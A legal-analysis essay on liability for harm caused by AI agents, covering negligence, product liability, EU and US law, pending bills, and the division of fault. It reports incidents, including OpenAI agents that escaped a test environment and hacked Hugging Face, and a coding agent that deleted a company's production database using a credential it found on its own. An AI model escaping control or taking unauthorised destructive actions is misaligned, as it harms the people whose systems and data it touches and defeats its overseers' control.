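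English law already has something close to vicarious liability for a few relationships. Some duties are non-delegable, which means a person who delegates the work remains responsible for it. The Taskforce's example is an NHS trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is also non-delegable. These duties protect patients and employees, but not strangers such as the gym customer.

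Some proposals go further and copy the employment rule. The law professor Anat Lior argued in 2020 that people who use AI should answer for it much as employers answer for employees. An expert group advising the European Commission made a narrower proposal in 2019, that a business using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable on the same terms as if it had used the human. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

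Under such a rule, a court would ask whether the harmful act would have been a wrong if a human employee had done it, and whether it fell within the agent's scope of authority. For example, if a bank clerk carelessly sends £4,800 instead of £480, the bank is liable to the person who loses the money, provided the clerk owed that person a duty. The bank would be equally liable if an AI agent made the same mistake, and the victim would not have to show that a manager or programmer was careless.

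It is hard to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine. An agent may make fewer mistakes than a clerk but make some that no clerk would. The expert group would start with the human standard and, once machines outperform humans, compare the system with other available technology. This approach is workable for common tasks such as payments, but less so for tasks that humans have never done at the same speed or scale.

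The analogy is also weaker for private users. Employers can train staff, set wages to reflect risks and insure against their mistakes. A person using an agent to do their shopping can do little of this. It would therefore make more sense to apply the rule to businesses and keep ordinary negligence for private users.

### Should whoever profits from the agent pay?

The main argument for making the business pay is that it should not keep the gains from an agent while strangers bear the losses. A business can also spread the cost across its customers. If one run in 10,000 causes a £2,000 loss, the business can cover every loss by adding 20p to the price of each run. If customers would not pay enough to cover the losses, the service may be doing more harm than good.

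Schneier also argues that if a company is liable for bad advice from a human adviser but not from an AI system, it has a reason to replace the adviser even when the system gives worse advice. Equal liability would remove that reason and spare victims from proving what happened inside a system they cannot inspect.

But profit is a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm. A small travel agency may earn a few pounds from an AI agent whose model it cannot examine or change. A&O Shearman describes companies in this position as a "squeezed middle", because they may owe compensation to people further down the supply chain but be unable to recover it from the larger companies above them. Profit also doesn't point to one party when the developer, the deployer and the user all benefit, or to anyone when a hobbyist runs free software for fun.

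Liability could also threaten useful services. Schneier estimates that Google's summaries contain errors 16,000 times a second, assuming a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. Most of those errors harm nobody, but even a tiny share could produce many claims. He accepts that liability might make some current uses of AI commercially unviable and seems to consider that acceptable for the sake of accuracy.

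The argument that whoever profits from an agent should bear the losses it causes is strongest against a business that sends an agent to deal with the public, because the business chose the task and can insure against mistakes. It is much weaker against a private user who pays £20 a month for help with errands. Liability on this basis also gives a business no incentive to take care if its contract terms can pass the whole loss to consumers.

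### California's AB 316

California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI includes systems whose output can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily covers agents.

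The word "used" makes the law apply to private users as well as companies, since the law has no exception for consumers and no minimum size. If Bird had lived in California, he could not have defended a claim by saying that the agent had acted alone.

AB 316 still lets a defendant raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Bird could have argued that he had no reason to expect a cancellation, that the booking supplier should have checked who was cancelling, or that the customer had suffered no loss that the law recognises. The claimant must still prove every element of negligence, because AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable.

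The banned defence is close to the permitted ones. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted by itself but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, so a careful lawyer will make the second argument. The law will therefore probably matter most against companies that present an agent's independence as a complete defence, and much less in disputes over what a user should have expected.

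### Unlawful acts that nobody intended

Criminal law is harder to apply than negligence because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. A user who orders an agent to break into a computer has that state of mind. The case is more difficult when the user gives a lawful instruction and the agent carries it out by unlawful means.

Krook extends the problem to people whom agents hire through online job platforms. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a rare poster, and the agent pays a courier to take one from a shop, falsely telling the courier that the owner has agreed. There may be nobody to convict, because the courier believes the agent and is not dishonest, the user never wanted a theft, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind in law. If the user had planned the theft, the law could treat the courier as an innocent instrument and convict the user.

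The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has the same limitation. Several of its offences require that a person "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. For some of them, prosecutors need only show that the damage was reckless, or that it happened at all, but the access must still be intentional. Another requires the person to cause damage intentionally by sending a program or command. A user who asks for a gym class and does not expect any unauthorised access would probably meet none of these tests. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires the defendant to know that the access or act is unauthorised.

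Victims can also sue under the American law, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they must prove a violation, which requires the same intent. They cannot use the Act to sue over negligently designed software. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. This is a reasonable worry about criminal liability, but a victim who can prove carelessness and a loss the law recognises could still win a negligence claim.

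A Senate subcommittee took up the problem on 30 September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents left a test environment and tried to steal data. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no ordinary user to blame. The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that having to prove intent could limit criminal cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices as other routes. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent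 carries out an attack.

Krook would change the criminal law for users too. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be an offence based on intent, and users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The first proposal is easier to defend, because strict liability could give an ordinary person a criminal record for an innocent instruction. That seems too harsh when a civil claim could compensate the victim.

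### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability for the people behind an agent, with separate tests for operators and developers. 葉 describes them as follows:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
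- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

It is unclear whose recklessness counts under the operator's test, since an agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. Before the announcement, Hawley described a plan to make users liable for "reckless deployment", which suggests that the user's own attitude to the risk would matter. On that reading, Bird would probably not be liable, because he did not know that his agent might break into anything. Someone who kept an agent running after it had hacked one website would be much more likely to be liable.

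Developers would face a stricter test than operators. An operator could be guilty only if it had actual knowledge, while a developer could be guilty if it should have known about a capability and did too little to control it. The stricter test reflects developers' better access to test results, but it comes close to making carelessness a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. A civil penalty would be easier to justify for a developer that honestly misjudged its safeguards.

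Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to introduce it. Either way, it was still a proposal, and it covers only hacking. Ordinary civil law would still apply if an agent defamed someone or paid the wrong invoice.

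## When the developer is liable

The neighbour whose ceiling came down may get nothing from a user who was careful. He could then sue the company that made the heating agent, either in negligence or under product liability. Under product liability, he must prove that the product was defective but often need not prove that anyone was careless. If different companies developed the model and the agent software, a defect in one company's work does not make the other's defective.

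### How an American product claim works

Suppose a developer sells an agent that can buy things with its user's saved card, with no spending limit and no confirmation step. A user asks it to restock printer ink, and overnight it places a non-refundable order for $6,000 of cartridges.

To win a product liability claim, the user must first persuade a court that the agent is a product. Product liability is mostly state law, but many courts follow a summary of it, the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, which defines products as tangible goods, plus things such as electricity that sellers distribute in a similar way. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court decided that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), another appeals court decided that an algorithm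 that helped judges choose whom to release before trial was not a product either. Plaintiffs have done better when they challenge how software works instead of what it tells people, and a user who complains that an agent had no spending limit is challenging how it works.

The user must then show a defect, either a bad design or an inadequate warning. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. California and some other states also let claimants argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

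A confirmation gate is an obvious alternative. Suppose the agent makes a million purchases a month, and 50 of them are mistakes costing $2,000 each. A gate that asks users to confirm purchases above $100 might appear 100,000 times, take five seconds each time and stop 40 of the mistakes. Users would spend about 139 hours on it, worth roughly $2,800 at $20 an hour, and avoid $80,000 of losses. If they read so carelessly that the gate stopped only five mistakes, they would still avoid $10,000 of losses. The user could also point to coding agents that already ask for approval, which makes it hard for the developer to call a gate impractical.

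The developer has a stronger defence if it supplied an approval gate and the user switched it off. In *Scarangella v Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court found no design defect where an experienced bus company had knowingly declined an optional reversing alarm. A business that has run agents for years might be in the same position as that company, but a consumer who chose "work faster" during setup would not.

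A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer told users about risks it knew of or should have known of. A useful warning would be specific, such as "This agent can place binding orders of any size without asking you," rather than "AI can make mistakes." Even a good warning does not protect third parties, who never see it, and it does not usually excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer.

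The developer may argue that the user misused the agent, for example by leaving it unattended overnight, but this defence works only if the misuse was unforeseeable. In *LeBouef v Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver died when a tyre failed at more than 100 miles an hour. Ford was still liable for failing to warn about the tyres, because it had sold a fast car and could expect some buyers to drive it fast. Developers advertise agents as able to work while the user sleeps, so leaving one unattended is hardly misuse.

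Changes made after the sale can shift liability more decisively. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the manufacturer was not liable when the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's courts later qualified this in *Liriano v Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, by holding that a manufacturer that knows people remove its guards may have to warn against it. A user who rewrites an agent's code to skip approvals resembles the factory, but one who turns off approvals in the settings menu is using the product as the developer built it.

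American courts treat the company that trained the model, unlike the company that sold the agent, much like a component maker, which is liable if the component is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product. A general-purpose model is not defective merely because another company's software let it use a credit card without a spending limit. The claim against the model's developer would be stronger if the model had exceeded a limit that the software had clearly specified.

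### *Garcia v Character Technologies*

The leading decision on whether an AI application is a product concerned Character Technologies' app, which lets people talk with AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged, among other things, that the app had no proper age checks and that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people.

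In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expression within it. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to accept the companies' argument that the characters' output was protected speech.

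The parties, and families with similar cases in other states, agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. That reading is fair, but the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

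Her distinction should help people harmed by agents more than people harmed by chatbots. A payment or a deleted file is not expression, so the developer would struggle to argue that free speech protects it. The attack on Scott Shambaugh is less clear because the words of the post caused the harm, though he might still complain about an agent that publishes accusations without asking anyone.

### Losses that product liability leaves out

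The user with $6,000 of ink has a strong argument that the AI system was a defective product, but would probably still lose a product liability claim because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to let ship operators use product liability to recover for faulty turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that a disappointed buyer should rely on contract, since buyers can negotiate a warranty or pay less for a product without one. That reasoning is less convincing for a consumer who has to accept the developer's standard terms than for a shipping company.

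Third parties face a similar limit, even though they had no chance to negotiate. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California denied the businesses compensation because their losses were purely financial, partly out of concern that such losses can spread indefinitely. An agent that books every restaurant table in a district could create the same problem.

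The outcome of claims over lost data is harder to predict. If an agent deletes a firm's customer database, the firm can argue that the data was property separate from the product. Some courts accept that electronic records are property, but others require physical damage. The developer may also argue that a database stored inside its own service was part of the product.

Users are left mostly with claims under a contract that the developer wrote. Many online services cap their liability at the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a user paying $20 a month would recover at most $240 of the $6,000. Under American law on the sale of goods, a clause that excludes liability for injuries from consumer products is presumed unfair, but one that excludes liability for commercial losses is not. Consumer protection law may help if the developer advertised the agent misleadingly. The contract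 does not bind third parties, so the neighbour with the ruined ceiling is better placed to recover than the user.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Article 4 of Directive 2024/2853 settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. The introductory recitals confirm that this covers AI systems, whether installed or used over the internet. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, might therefore have had a defence, depending on how he distributed it, but a company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would be liable for defects in it.

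Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What the defective agent does | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong dose of a medicine, which injures somebody | Yes |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Lets a home's pipes freeze | Yes |
| Deletes family photographs | Yes, for the financial loss, such as the cost of restoring them |
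| Ruins machinery used only for business | No |
| Deletes a firm's customer records | No |
| Emails somebody's records to a stranger | No, though data protection law may give a claim |
| Pays a bill ten times over | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The Directive treats mixed use oddly. Damage to a laptop used for both work and leisure is covered, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. A file used for both is not covered, because the exclusion for data omits the word "exclusively". The Directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property claims, and Article 15 prevents developers from excluding their liability by contract.

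A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a court considers foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and the effect of other products that connect to it. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration, and a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This largely answers a developer's argument that nobody could have predicted the harmful step.

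Under the older rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. A developer that still controls its software through updates now largely loses that defence. It can be liable for an update that made the agent worse, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Anyone else who substantially changes the agent outside the developer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as its manufacturer. This rule does not apply to a hobbyist who alters an agent only for personal use.

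The rules on evidence may help claimants most. Suppose the woman's neighbour lives in Lyon and sues the developer of her heating agent.

1. He presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the burst pipes and the thermostat's history.
2. Under Article 9, the court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
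3. If the developer fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The same follows if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. Once he has shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

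The developer can rebut each presumption, but may have no evidence to do so without logs. These rules therefore give developers a stronger reason to keep good logs than the AI Act's six-month minimum does. However, if a log never existed, a court might not count its absence as a failure to disclose.

A developer can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence is less persuasive now that agents' mistakes have been reported internationally.

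Where several companies are liable, such as the developers of the model and the software, Article 12 lets the injured person recover full compensation from any one of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU can be liable too.

Under Article 13, a claimant's own carelessness can reduce or defeat a claim against the developer, but another person's carelessness does not reduce it. If the woman ignored two low-temperature alerts, a court may reduce or refuse her claim for her own flat. The developer must still pay her neighbour in full and can then try to recover part of that money from her.

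The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to implement it in national law. An agent already on sale by then stays under the older rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. Governments often notify the EU of their implementing laws late, and the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists those notified so far. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

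Claimants have no similar help with losses outside the Directive, such as a mistaken payment. The separate AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped, but the Commission withdrew it because it saw no prospect of agreement. English law has adopted neither reform. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods or electricity", which may well exclude an agent supplied over the internet. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025.

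### Strict liability or negligence?

Even the EU's strict liability rules require a defect, and proving that an agent was defective can be close to proving that its developer was careless. Some scholars want developers to pay for certain harms without proof of a defect or carelessness.

In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that courts or legislatures should treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, because serious risks remain even when a developer takes reasonable care. He would also allow punitive damages when a modest accident shows that something much worse could have happened, because ordinary compensation cannot deter developers from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt them.

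To see the economic argument for strict liability, suppose an agent earns its developer $100,000 a month and causes strangers $300,000 in losses. A safeguard costing $50,000 a month would reduce those losses to $120,000. Under negligence, the developer should buy the safeguard and would then owe nothing for the remaining losses. It would make $50,000 a month while strangers lost $120,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $70,000 a month, so it would have to charge more, find a better safeguard or stop selling the agent. LawAI, a research institute, has published commentary making the same point, that people tend to do too much of an activity when others bear its costs.

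American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on developers by themselves. Ryan Calo's doubts, reported by Axios, fit the usual legal test, under which an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it remains highly risky despite reasonable care and is not in common use. Agents that millions of people use for errands would probably fail the second condition. Claimants would then have to show that a developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry is still working out what good practice is. Calo still thinks negligence law can push developers towards better testing, as it did in computer security. Courts treat a failure to follow safety standards and common practice as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, so each standard that developers adopt makes the next claim easier.

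Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Developers object that strict liability would make them pay for decisions they do not control. The same model may draft letters for one customer and run a warehouse for another, and its developer does not see what either customer allows it to do. Meta raised a version of this objection to SB 1047, a California safety bill vetoed in 2024, on behalf of developers who release their models openly. The objection is strongest for those developers, because they give their software away and cannot raise its price to cover claims. It is much weaker for a company that sells a finished agent, chooses its default settings and can monitor how it performs.

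OpenAI supports an Illinois bill that would protect developers from claims over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Developers would qualify if they did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. They could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses the term "carrot" for this type of bargain, in which developers receive immunity in return for measures such as audits. The Illinois version is flawed because publishing a safety plan is much cheaper than following one, and a developer that was merely careless would keep its immunity after a disaster.

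The Trump administration appears to want liability without new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The administration is relying on existing law, which mostly requires proof of negligence or a defect, although Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays or on how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her that it is also unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

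Strict liability seems most justified when a commercial agent harms a stranger, who has no contract with the developer and no way to judge the risk. It is harder to justify for users' own losses, because full refunds would give users less reason to set a spending limit and would make careful users pay for careless ones through higher prices.

### Five proposals in the United States

Five proposals would change the current law. The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the most detailed federal bill on product liability. It would let people sue over financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so the user with $6,000 of ink would have a claim. It would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

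Under the bill, a claimant could hold the developer liable by proving a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. Liability for a dangerous defect is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". As worded, the requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design applies only to the careless design claim, and it does not apply even there if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, notes that the bill does not define that term. A claimant with a choice might therefore prefer the strict claim.

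The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Such users would be liable as developers if they intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it. Even if they did neither, they might be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. A user who was merely careless would normally be dismissed from the case once a solvent developer was a party, though state negligence law would probably still apply. The bill has no clause reducing damages for a claimant's own carelessness, so courts would have to decide whether state rules on this apply.

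Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft is closest to what Weil wants, and it concentrates on the people with the fewest alternatives.

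The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, which would not by themselves compensate anyone. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the Act's discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. States could adopt stronger rules.

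The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. It would classify powerful general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. In judging whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether it supported approval of individual actions and whether people could realistically use that control. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard includes similar confirmation gates, but the bill applies its test to the model, and the gate is usually part of the agent software. A model developer could therefore be held liable for a gate that another company left out.

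The model bill would also require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. Like California's AB 316, it rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously. Its weakness is its definition of a deployer, which again includes people who use a model for themselves. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their conduct was a proximate cause of it. A careless consumer could then owe a stranger the whole loss, which a bill aimed at large developers should not allow.

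A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), avoids that problem by exempting users and deployers. It would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, gives the threshold as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

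| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Test | If the user was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; users and deployers who intentionally misuse or substantially modify the system, or who stand in for a developer that cannot answer for the harm | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Carelessness, broken warranty or defect | Developer can argue that the misuse was unforeseeable or that a modification was the sole cause |
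| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm to third parties by agents | Strict | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Unintended actions against third parties | Unclear | Unclear; an action the user ordered may not count as unintended |
| Model product liability bill | Developers, distributors and deployers, users included | Probably whatever state product law already covers | Defect | Developer must prove that somebody substantially altered the model; otherwise state law applies |
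| Model bill on catastrophes | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes only | Strict | Users are exempt |

The AI LEAD Act would make the largest difference for everyday harm caused by agents, because it is the only one of these that expressly covers financial loss to users. It would be better with a clear rule on the claimant's own fault, because otherwise a user who ignored three warnings might recover as much as a user who received none.

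### Hugging Face and the absence of a user

In most disputes the developer can blame the user's instructions or settings, but OpenAI was itself running the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. California's complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days (The Next Web, *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

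Public authorities acted first. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left for itself. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and alleges that the company responded mostly with public information and redacted documents.

LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group alleges OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI calls the claim meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks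 court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges a public nuisance and claims that OpenAI misled people about its testing, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) highlights the allegation that OpenAI lacked the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. That may be true, but a common failing can still be negligent, and if OpenAI knew its rivals had the same problem, the risk would have been easier to foresee.

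Foreseeability is the state's strongest point. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it also lists earlier cases at other organisations. A developer with that record would struggle to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable.

The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million misled users would make it $2.5 billion. The penalty would not go to Hugging Face as compensation in either case. Both suits are at an early stage, and no settlement has been announced.

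Product liability would help Hugging Face very little. Product rules in the US and the EU generally require that a product has been supplied, and the agents ran on test versions that OpenAI had not put on sale. As a company, Hugging Face also could not claim under the EU Directive, or apparently under the AI LEAD Act, which lets individuals and attorneys general sue. The model bill on catastrophes would apply only if the damage reached its thresholds. Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence, and OpenAI could argue that the cost of investigating the intrusion was pure economic loss. The CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts seem to fit the incident better, since both concern harm to outsiders and neither appears to depend on the sale of a product.

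## Dividing the loss when several parties are at fault

OpenAI has no user or outside deployer to share the cost of the Hugging Face incident with. But most commercial agents depend on several companies, and if more than one of them was careless, a court has to decide how much each one pays.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The database held PocketOS's customers' live data and was stored with the cloud provider Railway.

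The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He explains that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had trouble with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do, using another credential it had found in an unrelated file.

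By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave ABC News similar accounts, saying the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and emergency work, much of which fell on rental firms that had never dealt with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

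| Firm | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User | The task, the project's safety rules, where it stored credentials, and whether it kept a recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor | Agent company | Which commands the agent could run without approval |
| Anthropic | Model developer | How reliably the model followed instructions not to do destructive things |
| Railway | Cloud provider | What each credential allowed, whether deletions took effect at once, and its own backups |

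Only PocketOS and Railway have given detailed first-hand accounts, and they disagree about the credential. Crane says that PocketOS created it to manage web domains, and that Railway neither warned of its wider powers nor offered a way to restrict such credentials. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower types that a customer could have chosen, but concedes that the process for creating a credential did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. Railway also acknowledges that its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the older route the agent used did not. It has since added the delay to that route.

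Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says much less about his own company's choices, such as relying on Railway for its only recent backup. His post is the main source for what Cursor and Anthropic did, and it quotes Cursor's advertised safeguards and the agent's "confession". The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as is any explanation that a model writes afterwards. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions a claim or any compensation.

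### Splitting a $100,000 loss

Suppose a similar deletion permanently destroys a user's data and costs them $100,000, and a court decides that all four parties were careless. The shares below were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anyone's fault in the PocketOS case.

| Party | Possible failing | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured user | Left a powerful credential within the agent's reach | 30% | $30,000 |
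| Agent company | No confirmation gate before deletions | 40% | $40,000 |
| Model developer | Released a model that it knew sometimes ignored such rules | 10% | $10,000 |
| Cloud provider | Deleted data immediately and permanently | 20% | $20,000 |

This is comparative fault, which divides a loss by each party's percentage of fault, including the injured person's. The user bears $30,000 of the loss and recovers the other $70,000 if the companies can pay. For now, we assume that the user has a valid negligence claim against each company and that no contract limits those claims.

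If the agent company is insolvent and cannot pay its $40,000 share, the liability rule determines who bears that loss. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the user collects $30,000, with $10,000 from one solvent company and $20,000 from the other. Under joint and several liability, the user can recover the full $70,000 from either solvent company, and those two companies bear the missing $40,000. A third rule divides the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the user, in proportion to their fault. The user's 30 percent is half of the remaining 60 percent, so the user absorbs $20,000 of the missing share and recovers $50,000.

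The rental firms' position would be different because they did nothing wrong. If one of them had lost the $100,000, the user would be a defendant with a 30% share.

| Rule when the agent company cannot pay | User who was 30% at fault recovers | Blameless third party recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Missing share spread by fault | $50,000 | $100,000 |

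Joint and several liability is easy to defend when the victim is a blameless third party, because a careless company should bear the risk of another's insolvency before the victim does. It is harsher when the claimant was also careless. If a user with 30% of the fault loses $100,000 and the party with 60% is insolvent, a model developer with 10% might have to pay the user $70,000. Dividing the insolvent party's share among the others, including the user, in proportion to fault seems fairest, because it fully protects innocent third parties and makes a careless user share the risk.

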